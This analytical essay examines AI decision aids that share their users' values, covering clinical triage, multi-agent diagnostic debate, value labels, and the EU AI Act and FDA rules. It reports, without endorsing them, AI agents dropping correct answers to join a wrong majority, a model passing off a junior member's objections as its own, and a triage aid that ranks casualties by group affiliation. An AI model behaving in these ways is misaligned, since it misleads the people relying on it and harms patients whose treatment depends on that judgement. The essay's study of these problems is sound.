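A model can also pass on a person's sincere dissent. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares a model that writes its own objections to the majority with one that rewords objections sent privately by a junior member. The second model presents these objections as its own to keep the junior member anonymous, so the group doesn't know that anyone believes them. Participants often felt less safe and less satisfied with this arrangement.

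### A model that argues with a group

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had a language model play devil's advocate in an experiment with 350 people in 120 small groups. The groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member made a prediction alone and saw one from a program, RiskComp, and then the group discussed the case in a chat and voted. In most groups, GPT-3.5 joined the chat and argued either against RiskComp or against the majority's first view. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout.

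Only one of the four versions produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy, and only barely (p = 0.047). Groups were 0.135 standard deviations more accurate when the model argued against RiskComp throughout the discussion. For yes-or-no decisions, this is at most about 7 percentage points, or one extra correct decision in every 15. With four versions tested, luck alone could produce at least one such result up to a fifth of the time.

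The groups' accuracy also improved mainly where they needed less help, on the defendants whose outcomes RiskComp predicted more accurately. Chiang and colleagues had deliberately trained RiskComp without Black defendants who had relatively few previous offences. In the experiment its predictions were correct for 37.5 per cent of these defendants and 62.5 per cent of the others. GPT-3.5 had no information about this gap in the training data, so there was no particular reason for its objections to be stronger for the excluded group.

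Arguing against the majority had no significant effect on accuracy. This is discouraging for a value-matched aid, because when Dr Rao and her aid agree, any objection to the aid is also an objection to her. Chiang and colleagues suggest that people may lose confidence and withdraw when a model argues against their view.

Members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest, at 4.11 out of 5. They also found their teammates' information less useful than members of groups without a devil's advocate did. A hospital that chose between designs by asking users which they liked might therefore reject the one that led to the most accurate decisions.

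### A second opinion beside the recommendation

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested a simpler arrangement, in which the second adviser gives an answer but no argument. Online workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with recommendations from an AI that judged 15 of them correctly. Some also saw the judgement of another worker who had not seen the AI's answer.

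In the first experiment, with 428 people, second opinions made participants less likely to follow the AI's mistakes but more likely to reject its correct answers. When the second opinions usually agreed with the AI, participants followed its mistakes 12 percentage points less often and rejected its correct answers 6 points more often. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, a participant would gain 0.6 correct answers and lose 0.9 over 20 reviews, though accuracy did not change significantly. At these rates, a second opinion improves accuracy only if the first adviser is wrong more than about a third of the time.

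When one of these second opinions contradicted the AI, the odds that a participant followed the AI were about 70 per cent lower than without second opinions, whether the AI was right or wrong. Participants were therefore not using the disagreement to work out which adviser was right. In a second experiment with 516 people, Lu and colleagues attributed the same opinions to either another worker or another AI, and found no significant difference. They suggest giving the reasons behind a second opinion, so that people have something to compare.

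In a third experiment, with 336 people, a second opinion appeared only if someone pressed a button. Fewer than four in ten of those with the button used it. People who used it and whose second adviser usually agreed with the AI accepted 47 per cent of the AI's mistakes, compared with 61 per cent for similar people who had no button. They were not significantly more likely to reject its correct answers. This is the most promising result of the three experiments, but it comes from 31 people who chose to see a second opinion and may have been more careful anyway.

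### Models that argue with each other

In some systems, several copies of a model, or "agents", debate the case before the doctor sees anything. Ke, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations*, gave GPT-4 agents 16 real cases that doctors had misdiagnosed because of a cognitive bias. One agent proposed a diagnosis, a second acted as devil's advocate, and one or two others advised or took notes. The first diagnosis was wrong in all 80 runs. After discussion, the best version had the right diagnosis among its top two in 76 per cent of runs, while three doctors scored 48 per cent on the same cases.

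These cases suited a devil's advocate unusually well. Ke and colleagues told the first agent to make quick assumptions, and its first diagnosis was always wrong, so changing it could do no harm. All three versions they tested included the devil's advocate, so the study cannot show how much that role contributed.

*Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Almasoud, 2026) tested AI agents on 302 cases in which the first answer was often right. A single GPT-5.1 agent scored 48.5 per cent, with half marks for near misses. In the debate version, one agent proposed a diagnosis, a critic had to find evidence against it however strong the diagnosis was, the proposer replied, and a judge decided. This version scored 27.3 per cent. Three specialist agents that worked separately before a chairman combined their opinions scored 49.8 per cent.

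The right diagnosis came up in 44 per cent of the debates, so the judge often saw it and rejected it. Sometimes the judge dropped a correct diagnosis because of doubts the critic was forced to raise. At other times the judge ignored valid criticism because of the proposer's defence.

A critic does less damage in some other systems, but it may not help. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) report in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* that their diagnostic agent was right in 88.4 per cent of cases alone and 87.1 per cent with a critic. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026) may offer a better instruction. Its devil's advocate must keep a diagnosis unless it can give a specific counterargument from the patient's notes, so its objections depend on the case and are closer to sincere dissent.

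Almasoud's judge was also GPT-5.1. Supporters of debate hope that a human judge can choose between two arguments even when she could not have found the answer herself. Unlike Almasoud's judge, a doctor could go back to the patient and check a disputed claim. But, as with the judicial design, one side will be arguing for the diagnosis she already has in mind. Chiang and colleagues' groups were in a similar position to human judges, although RiskComp could not reply to them, and the groups gained little.

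It also matters when the agents see each other's answers. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026), three agents answered medical exam questions, read a summary of each other's analyses and answered again. With Qwen3-32B on American questions, the agents were unanimous 81 per cent of the time before consultation and 97 per cent after it, but the accuracy of their unanimous answers fell from 90 to 84.5 per cent.

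The agents tended to adopt the majority's answer largely regardless of whether it was right. Across the models and question sets, a lone agent with the correct answer switched to a wrong majority's answer 59 to 72 per cent of the time. Lone agents with a wrong answer adopted the majority's only slightly more often. Consultation left overall accuracy almost unchanged, but it made agreement nearly useless as a sign that an answer was correct. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend using the votes cast before consultation to decide which answers a clinician should check. Likewise, a doctor who consults several aids should see the recommendation each one made before it received the other aids' answers or her own.

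### A panel of aids with different values

Designers could also show the user several aids that have different values but use the same medical estimates, instead of one aid that shares her values. Any disagreement between the aids would then come from their values, and she would need to settle which values to apply only if they disagreed. Different language models would also give her a range of values, but their estimates would differ too, so she could not easily tell whether a disagreement came from values or estimates.

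Suppose a medic has one place on a helicopter and three casualties. Evacuation would raise the chance of survival from 50 to 80 per cent for a soldier in her own unit, from 30 to 75 per cent for an older civilian, and from 97 to 99 per cent for a young civilian with what looks like a minor wound. If they survive, they can expect to live another 50, 30 and 60 years respectively. The table shows the benefit of evacuating each casualty according to three profiles.

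| Profile | Soldier | Older civilian | Young civilian | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every life counts equally | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.02 | Older civilian |
| The medic's own unit counts double | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.02 | Soldier |
| Every year of life counts equally | 15 years | 13.5 years | 1.2 years | Soldier |

If the medic favours her own unit, a matched aid would use the second profile and just recommend the soldier. The panel shows her that this recommendation depends on values, and can also show how much. For someone who counts lives rather than years, the soldier comes first only if his life counts more than 1.5 times as much as a stranger's (0.45 / 0.30).

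She should not treat the result as a two-to-one vote for the soldier, because whoever chose the profiles also determined the majority, and a fourth profile could have produced a tie. The unanimous part of the answer is more useful. The young civilian can wait under all three profiles, so she doesn't need to think about values in his case.

She does need to think about the facts. The three aids use the same estimates, so their agreement is no evidence that the estimates are right. Suppose the young man is bleeding internally, and evacuation would raise his chance of survival from 25 to 95 per cent. He should then go first on every profile, with a benefit of 0.70 on the first two and 42 years on the third. A second medic who examined him might discover this, but adding a fourth profile would not help because it would use the same estimates.

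### How extra advisers can mislead

Advisers that share training tend to make the same mistakes. A single run of Qwen3-32B got about 83 per cent of the American exam questions right. If three agents each got about 17 per cent wrong independently, all three would be wrong on about 0.5 per cent of the questions. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, three copies of one model played different specialists, and all three gave the same wrong answer on 8.2 per cent of the questions before any consultation.

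Using different models should help. On Vietnamese questions, three different models were unanimous 40 per cent of the time before consultation, compared with 72 per cent for three copies of Qwen3-32B. Some of that drop comes from including a much weaker model, and models from different companies still learn from many of the same texts.

An adviser with different information is a safer choice. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision in which members could identify the best candidate only by combining what each of them knew. The paper's subtitle is "Dissent as a facilitator for decision quality". Dr Anwar's patient is a similar case, because a nurse who had talked to his family would know about his brother, which rereading the chart would not reveal.

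A user with several advisers can also pick the one that agrees with her. Suppose Dr Anwar has the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question and consults independent advisers that are each right 80 per cent of the time. A single adviser will support her mistake 20 per cent of the time. With three, the chance that at least one supports it is 49 per cent (1 − 0.8³), and with five it is 67 per cent. If she stops looking once an adviser agrees with her, each extra adviser available makes her more likely to keep her wrong answer.

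In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, one trainee describes consulting language models for diagnoses they might have missed: "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." This is a sensible way to treat a fallible model, but it could also lead a doctor to keep a wrong diagnosis. Several of the trainees used language models for reassurance, so a panel of advisers should show all its answers together to prevent users from stopping at the first one they like.

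Showing one adviser on each side can make a settled question look open. If a patient has a 95 per cent chance of having tuberculosis, an aid will recommend waiting only if it counts a needless treatment as more than 19 times as bad as a missed case. A designer can always add an adviser with those values. It would be more honest to show users this 19-to-1 threshold than to display "treat" and "wait" side by side.

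Finally, extra advice takes effort to read. Kuai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Within the MDT Room*, point out that most systems for debating rare diseases give clinicians a long transcript that is hard to inspect, and they offer a workspace with three linked views instead. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) limits its devil's advocate to 75 words. Even short objections may not seem worthwhile. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior group member was glad to find that "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion", but another preferred to decide without the AI if the outcome would be the same, "because it's better to use less energy".

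### When to call in dissent

A second adviser is worth consulting when the expected benefit of correcting a mistake exceeds the expected harm of spoiling a right decision, plus the cost of the time:

P(wrong) × P(dissent corrects her) × cost of her mistake > P(right) × P(dissent misleads her) × cost of the new mistake + cost of time

Lu and colleagues' figures of 12 and 6 per cent can serve as estimates of the two effects of dissent, although a hospital would have to measure its own. If both mistakes are equally bad, and ignoring the time it takes, dissent is worthwhile when the user is wrong more than about a third of the time. When Dr Sen and her aid agree to wait, dissent is worthwhile on her three-to-one weighting if more than about 15 per cent of such patients have the disease. High stakes justify a second adviser even when the first is usually right, provided that the mistake the second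 might correct is the more harmful one.

Close calls also justify a second adviser, because the user is more likely to be wrong in them. One way to find them is to run the aid several times and check whether its answers agree. Zhang and colleagues ran their agent five times on each case. In the half of cases where its diagnosis was most consistent, it was right 98.9 per cent of the time, so a hospital could use the second adviser only for the other half. *A Discordance-Aware Multimodal Framework with Multi-Agent Clinical Reasoning* (2026) applies a similar rule to knee osteoarthritis. Its agents debate only if a patient's pain and joint damage are sufficiently mismatched, or if two agents interpret the case differently.

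Neither rule would catch an aid that has copied its user's mistake, because such an aid can be perfectly consistent. Dr Rao's aid would recommend waiting every time it was given the same office worker's case. To catch such mistakes, a hospital could run a second aid in the background, with no access to her records. It would interrupt her only when its estimate, combined with her stated ratio, led to a different decision. In the office worker's case, an estimate of 18 per cent and a ratio of 1:9 would be enough to trigger an interruption.

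The hospital should also count how often each doctor and her aid disagree. Dr Anwar and an independent aid would disagree in 38 cases out of 100 at the accuracy assumed for them. If they actually disagreed in only 4, the hospital should send a random sample of the cases where they agreed to a colleague who has seen neither answer. The colleague should talk to the patients as well as read their charts, since nobody entered the brother's tuberculosis in a chart.

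## Who should set the values in a clinical or official aid

Dr Anwar set the ratio in her aid, but the result will affect the man with the cough. He might have chosen a different ratio, as might the hospital, the insurer that pays for his treatment, or a legislature. Each of them would guard against some biases but introduce others.

### Leaving it to the professional

The main practical reason to let doctors choose is that an aid can't help if they don't trust it enough to use it. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Value Alignment Is Becoming Healthcare AI’s Defining Issue* reports a panel discussion in which Andrew Ibrahim, a surgeon and chief clinical officer of Viz.ai, said that clinicians will adopt AI only as fast as they come to trust it. In the triage evaluation, medics did mostly delegate to the matched aid over the untuned one. But Ibrahim thinks clinicians want to see which data a recommendation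 is based on and how the software reached it. An aid could show Dr Anwar both without sharing her ratio.

The other reason is that professionals answer for their own judgement. If the man comes to harm, Dr Anwar will have to explain her decision to his family, her employer and perhaps a court. It would be unfair to blame her for a weighting she rejects. This is a good argument for letting her override the aid, but a weaker one for letting her set its default, because she can answer for departing from a hospital's ratio just as well as for following her own. A colleague can also check her reasons more easily if there is a standard to compare them with.

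Letting the doctor set the values protects her from those that a developer or insurer has built in without telling her. It does not reduce her own confirmation bias, and it lets her adjust the aid to get the answer she wants, as when Dr Anwar raised the weight on side effects until the recommendation changed.

### Discovery and palatability

Kostick-Quenet accepts that trust matters, but thinks developers are drawing the wrong lesson from it. When users disagree about which information deserves priority, AI companies have begun to let each user decide. Users then like the product more, and the company avoids a hard judgement. But people's online behaviour suggests that they prefer information that fits their beliefs, even if they also value accuracy.

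She therefore distinguishes customisation that helps software discover something verifiable from customisation that makes its delivery of information palatable. An imaging tool might do the first by adjusting to a hospital's old scanner and so finding nodules it would have missed. It might do the second by learning that a radiologist usually dismisses small nodules and no longer highlighting them. The radiologist will probably be pleased with the second change, but that is no evidence of whether it is a good one. It could be good if such nodules are nearly always harmless. The hospital would have to follow up the patients to find out.

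Dr Anwar's ratio does not fit either category well. It provides no new information about the patient, but using it doesn't withhold any from her, since the aid shows everyone the same 35 per cent. Kostick-Quenet's objection is strongest against aids that choose which facts to show, and weaker against an aid that applies a stated weight after calculating the probability.

In her best example, the bias affects people other than the user. Some AI "scribes", which write up a doctor's notes, adapt to the details that the doctor usually includes. The doctor's biases may then enter the patient's record and influence what later doctors think. If Dr Rao rarely mentions exposure to tuberculosis when she sees office workers, her scribe may learn to leave it out. The notes would then give the next doctor, and that doctor's aid, no sign that anything was missing.

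Kostick-Quenet would allow customisation, but proposes that hospitals, developers and policymakers limit how far an aid accommodates its user's preferences. She also proposes that hospitals regularly audit the effects on decisions and on patients' health. An audit should check in particular that the aid has not dropped a strongly predictive variable because the user dislikes it. Developers would also write "design impact statements" explaining how customising an aid might exclude important information or perpetuate a bias, and documenting which settings they had personalised.

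The audits are the most useful of these proposals, because an impact statement comes from the company that profits from the customisation. But someone also has to set the values for an audit. Suppose personalising an aid changed its recommendation from treating to waiting for 60 patients out of 1,000, and 15 of the 60 had the disease. The change spared 45 people a needless treatment and missed 15 cases. It is a clear improvement by Dr Anwar's ratio. Dr Sen counts a missed case as three needless treatments, so the gains and losses are equal (15 × 3 = 45). Dr Rao, on reflection, counts it as nine, so the missed cases count for 135 and the personalisation did harm. An auditor who used whatever ratio the aid had learned would approve almost any personalisation.

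Kostick-Quenet's article is an argument, not an experiment, and it relies heavily on the history of social media. She acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much harm the same approach will do in generative AI. Her case for limits is strongest where a decision affects someone who did not choose the settings, as nearly all decisions in medicine and government do.

### Which doctor the patient happens to see

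Researchers call a difference in treatment unwarranted when neither the patients' illnesses nor their preferences explain it. In a classic 1973 study of Vermont, John Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn reported that the rate of tonsil removal ranged from 13 to 151 per 10,000 people between areas served by different hospitals. Rates of throat illness are unlikely to have varied twelvefold across one small state.

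If each doctor's aid copies that doctor's values, such differences will persist. Suppose Dr Rao, Dr Sen and Dr Anwar each see 600 patients whose probabilities of tuberculosis are spread evenly between 0 and 60 per cent, and all three judge the probabilities correctly. With matched aids, each doctor applies her own threshold. Now suppose they share one aid with a threshold of 25 per cent, and each doctor follows its recommendation in half of the cases where it differs from hers.

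| Doctor | Own threshold | Patients treated with a matched aid | Patients treated with a shared aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Rao | 10% | 500 | 425 |
| Dr Sen | 25% | 350 | 350 |
| Dr Anwar | 50% | 100 | 225 |

The shared aid reduces the gap between Dr Rao and Dr Anwar from 400 patients to 200, while the matched aids leave it at 400. The matched aids might also make the gap harder to close, because each doctor now has software that supports her view.

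Matching does reduce one kind of unfairness. A doctor may treat at 40 per cent on Monday and wait at 60 per cent on Friday, when she is tired. An aid that holds her to 50 per cent would give her own patients more equal treatment, but treatment would still differ depending on which doctor a patient saw. Less variation is not always better, because a shared aid with a bad threshold would spread the same mistake to every doctor in the hospital.

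In government, the case for personal ratios is weaker still, since officials are supposed to apply public rules. Suppose one benefits officer thinks that wrongly stopping a family's payments is ten times as bad as paying a fraudulent claim, and another thinks it is twice as bad. By the threshold formula, the first should stop payments when the probability of fraud exceeds 91 per cent, and the second when it exceeds 67 per cent. A family with a 75 per cent score would keep or lose its income depending on which officer handled its file, and few people would accept an officer's greater worry about fraud as a reason for losing it.

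### Letting the patient choose

The man with the cough would suffer any liver damage or untreated infection, so he has a better claim than Dr Anwar to weigh one against the other. If he sets the ratio, his treatment no longer depends on her temperament. Two patients with the same illness may still get different treatment, but that difference is warranted because it reflects what each of them wants.

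Letting the patient set the values introduces biases too. He may fear a side effect because a cousin had it, or may have learned the risks from a doctor who exaggerates them. Some patients don't want to take part in the decision, and others are unconscious, so an aid needs default values anyway.

Other people's interests are a harder problem. If the man has untreated tuberculosis, he may infect his family, yet his own weights could leave out their interests. The argument for letting the affected person choose works well only when that person bears the consequences of both mistakes. It fails completely for a benefits claimant, who would rationally set the threshold for stopping payments at 100 per cent.

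In practice, a language model may also acknowledge a patient's values without acting on them. In Basu's small experiment, statements about risk had the largest effect on how aggressive the recommendations were, at 31 per cent of the maximum possible shift, and statements about how much the patient wanted to control the decision had the smallest, at 9 per cent. The small effect is partly to be expected, since wanting to decide for oneself does not imply wanting more or less treatment. But a patient who wants control cannot rely on the recommendation to show whether the model has taken this into account. Basu adds that a mismatch between a patient's values and the recommendation may matter most for patients with little power to override AI-influenced advice, such as many on Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes.

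### Letting the institution choose

A hospital can even out the quirks of individual doctors and defend one ratio in public. It can also allow for local conditions, which matter because recommending a drug that local patients cannot get is useless, however good the evidence for it. Kohane, who led the paper on hidden values in clinical AI, thinks developers should fine-tune models to reflect such local differences. According to Harvard Magazine, his Human Values Project is testing models in places such as the Indian countryside and Chinese and American cities to see how well they match each community's decisions and whether adjusting them improves the match.

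But institutions have financial interests. Kohane's paper *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* gives the example of a sixty-year-old man with lower back pain. An aid shaped by a hospital that charges for each service recommends a scan, which could rule out rare but serious causes and also brings in money. An aid tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physical therapy. A doctor could defend either recommendation on medical grounds, so neither looks like a financial decision.

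A Medicare pilot shows why outsiders need to see the records. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, is using AI in the pilot to help decide in advance whether to pay for certain treatments. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the companies that supply the AI earn part of their income from the savings on denied requests. In Texas, the AI approved 62 per cent of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest approved 58 per cent of them, which raised the overall approval rate to 84 per cent. The review therefore mattered, but the figures do not prove that the payments biased the AI, which may have passed doubtful cases to a human. The public knows about the review's effect only because a campaign group sued for the records.

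Public statements of principle do little to settle an aid's weights. *Values and Principles* (2026), a guide to AI governance at academic medical centres, says that these centres all publish roughly the same principles, including patient safety, equity and transparency, and that publishing them does not ensure they are followed. A hospital committed to patient safety still has to choose between Dr Anwar's ratio and Dr Sen's, because both doctors are trying to keep patients safe.

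### Preferences that nobody may choose

The law can overrule doctors, patients and hospitals, but it is better suited to ruling out some preferences than to fixing a ratio for a particular disease. It seldom fixes such a ratio, and a mistaken one would apply everywhere until somebody amended it.

Battlefield triage is the hardest case. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine who is treated first among the wounded, and it protects the enemy's wounded as well as a medic's own comrades. The In the Moment aid that was tuned to favour its user's side chose a wounded comrade over an enemy fighter. The comrade's injuries might lawfully have put him first, but the reason the aid gave was his group affiliation, which is not a medical reason. It would presumably have chosen him even if his wound had been less serious.

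Two of the four attributes in the programme's evaluation, affiliation focus and merit focus, conflict with the rule when they decide the order of treatment. For example, a bomber who is bleeding to death has the more urgent wound, whatever he did. The other two, personal safety and search or stay, leave more room for personal judgement because they do not rank patients by who they are.

In the panel of aids for the medic with one helicopter place, the same rule would remove the profile that counts her own unit double, because that weighting is not permissible. Counting every life equally is clearly permissible. Counting years of life is debatable, because age affects a patient's prospects but is not itself an urgent medical need.

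The programme studies what makes people trust an aid, and measuring a tendency does not endorse it. An army that knows which medics favour their own side can also train them. According to DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024), the programme has advisers on ethical, legal and societal questions, including what makes a person trustworthy. But the programme measures the trust of medics, and nobody asks the wounded on the other side to rate the aid. A medic's comrades may trust her because she puts them first, while the wounded on the other side would see the same trait as a reason to distrust her.

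Kohane compares the arrival of medical AI to the Napoleonic-era invention of triage, which put survival ahead of military rank. On that account, an aid that puts a medic's own unit first would undo some of what triage achieved. Developers can test for this by running each case twice, swapping the patients' uniforms the second time but leaving their wounds unchanged. If the order of treatment changes, the aid has used a forbidden preference. A hospital could run the same test by changing a patient's surname or job.

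### Dividing the settings

These arguments point towards dividing control of the value settings among the law, the hospital, the patient and the doctor, with nobody able to set the probability. The law and the hospital would remove forbidden preferences. The hospital would then publish a default and a permitted range, the patient could choose within that range, and the doctor could override the result if she recorded a reason.

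Suppose the default for the man with the cough is Dr Sen's ratio of three to one. With his probability of disease at 35 per cent, the aid recommends treatment. If he dreads liver damage and rates the two mistakes as equally bad, it recommends waiting. To protect his family from infection, the hospital could require that a missed case count at least twice as much as a needless treatment, which would cap the treatment threshold at 33 per cent. The aid would then recommend treating him on any permitted ratio, although he could still refuse.

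Dr Anwar would lose some control and might use the aid less, but the hospital could see when she disagreed with it. If she overrode the default in the same direction every week, the hospital could ask whether she had a better ratio or a blind spot. It could not do this if the aid had quietly been adjusted to match her view.

### Labels for the values in a model

Most buyers cannot tell which values a model favours, so *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* proposes a "Values In the Model" label, which Basu compares to the nutrition label on food. It would disclose whether a model tends to favour intervention or caution, how it weighs a patient's autonomy against preventing harm, and how much priority it gives to saving resources.

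Some of the information on the label would come from the developer, such as whether the company had deliberately trained the model to recommend more procedures. The rest would come from tests in which clinicians, patients, insurers, public health experts and others answered a large set of cases where values conflict, such as whether to place a feeding tube against a patient's will. The label would report how often the model's answers matched those of the majority of each group. Before buying a model, a hospital would want to know if it agreed with most insurers but disagreed with most patients. The cases would need to be replaced regularly, because well-known tests tend to end up in developers' training data.

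The label would also separate decisions about an individual's care from decisions about money and scarce resources. For example, the doctor treating the man with back pain could see that a cautious recommendation came from an insurer's priorities and not from a judgement about the man's spine.

Basu's results suggest that one label per model would be too crude, since GPT-5.2 was more aggressive in the heart case than in the cancer case. Asking a model to describe its own leaning cannot replace testing it. When Basu asked GPT-5.2 to do this, to make it respond better to patients' values, the improvement was not statistically significant. Basu also notes that the proposers themselves concluded that no existing organisation has the combined expertise in AI, medicine and ethics to run such a scheme.

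Labelling a value-matched aid raises two further difficulties. First, a label describes the model as sold, so it becomes misleading once the aid has adapted to its user. It would have to show how far users can change the settings and, ideally, each doctor's current settings. Second, labels make it easier for doctors to choose an aid that agrees with them. Dr Anwar might need to try dozens of cases to discover which model shares her caution, but labels could let her find it in a minute. Labels therefore do more good when a committee buys for everyone than when a doctor chooses for herself.

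### European rules on oversight

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws to mention a psychological bias by name. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations for a person to act on.

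These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to safety law, which include many medical devices. A system already on the market by then will be covered only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether an aid's gradual adaptation to its user would count as a significant design change. The Act does not cover systems built only for military use, so it would not apply to a battlefield triage aid.

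Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. They also note that the Act requires developers to make awareness of the bias possible but does not explicitly require them to reduce it, so a company might treat a warning in the manual as enough. The hospital or agency that uses the system controls many of the causes, such as workload. The Act requires it to assign trained and competent overseers, but does not mention the bias in that requirement.

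The omission of confirmation bias matters most when an aid shares its user's values. Article 14 gives Dr Anwar the power to override her aid, but she has no reason to use it when she agrees with the recommendation. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law's focus may encourage developers to design systems that people overrule too often, because the Act seems to tolerate human mistakes more than undue influence by a machine. A doctor who dismissed every recommendation she disliked would then appear to be overseeing the aid well.

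Enforcement would be difficult too. A single decision rarely proves bias, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who might check time stamps for signs that an overseer was not paying attention. A quick approval could mean that Dr Anwar deferred to the aid, or that its advice matched what she already thought.

Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to compare a decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose developer promises that it will select women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate for men. If it picks three women out of ten and four men out of ten, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, and picking one more woman would make the rates equal. An overseer could call that unfair or attribute it to chance. A dispute over Dr Anwar's ratio would be harder still to settle, because no later event could show that her weights were wrong. Laux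 and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people use AI. Such standards could cover confirmation bias without a change in the law.

### American rules on decision aids

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts some decision aids for health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. An exempt aid must work from medical information but must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also support a professional's judgement without replacing it, and let her review the basis of each recommendation so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

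Dr Anwar's aid would therefore count as a device if it analysed the man's X-ray itself, but might be exempt if it used a radiologist's written report. The FDA's examples of exempt software also include sets of standard orders tailored to "clinician preference", a mild form of matching, provided they meet the other conditions. But software that gives recommendations directly to patients counts as a device, so an app that let the man set his own threshold and advised him could face stricter rules than one that let his doctor set it.

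The guidance is hard to apply to an aid that advises one doctor to treat and another to wait. The FDA normally expects an exempt aid to offer options. It will not enforce the device rules against an aid that gives a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate", but the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance does not define how developers should judge that. At 35 per cent, treating and waiting are both defensible, which is why the aid has a setting, so on a strict reading it could not recommend just one of them. Yet one of the FDA's examples is software that sends a patient with chronic back pain either to conservative care or to a surgeon, a choice on which reasonable doctors often differ. A developer could avoid the question by showing both options in order of preference,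 which the guidance plainly allows.

The FDA discusses automation bias and concludes that aids for urgent decisions cannot be exempt, because a doctor has too little time to review the reasons. Like the AI Act, the guidance does not deal with a doctor who is overconfident in her own view. She is supposed to rely on her own judgement, and with an aid that repeats it, she does. The FDA recommends that developers describe the data, the general method and the results of validation, but it does not specifically ask them to show which weights the user has set or how the recommendation would change without them. (The guidance is also not binding.)

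Another American rule, which is about to disappear, came closer to requiring a label. Since January 2025, federally certified health record software has had to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool it offers. Nonalgorithmic describes them as including who built and paid for the tool, whom it is for, what data it learned from, how well it works and how the developer will monitor it. The items it describes don't include the weight given to one outcome against another, but knowing who paid for a tool is a useful clue.

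On 28 December 2026, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) will remove this requirement and developers' duty to manage the tools' risks. ONC, the federal office that oversees health record software, originally proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule drops only 14, but it still removes the AI disclosures. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the expected savings from the whole rule at $1.55 billion.

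The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination already cover the safety of algorithms. Clinicians probably did rarely open the disclosures, but a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters pointed out that the hospital staff who buy and monitor software were the real readers. Many of these tools also fall outside the FDA's review. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their contracts and to keep their own records of overridden recommendations. A hospital that does so should add the default weights, the range of settings and a log of every change a user makes.

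### Neutrality in government purchasing

An official can also choose a language model because it shares the official's politics. An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 told US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The order also allowed vendors to show that they comply by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions, which would give a buyer some of the information a value label would.

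The order restricts only what the developer builds in. If an officer writes in a chatbot's custom instructions that most claimants exaggerate, the officer has prompted the slant, so the exception seems to cover the answers that follow. The order also does not stop an official from trying several approved models and keeping the most agreeable one. It applies only to language models, so it does not cover a conventional risk score with a political judgement in its threshold.

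Neutrality is also hard to define for a decision that requires weighing competing concerns. The benefits officers with thresholds of 67 and 91 per cent disagree about how bad it is to take money from an honest family, and any threshold implies a position on that. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, but another government might well regard it as a value to promote. An agency could deal with this more directly by publishing the threshold and applying it to every claimant. Voters could then object to the number, and an officer who preferred a different one would have to argue for it openly.
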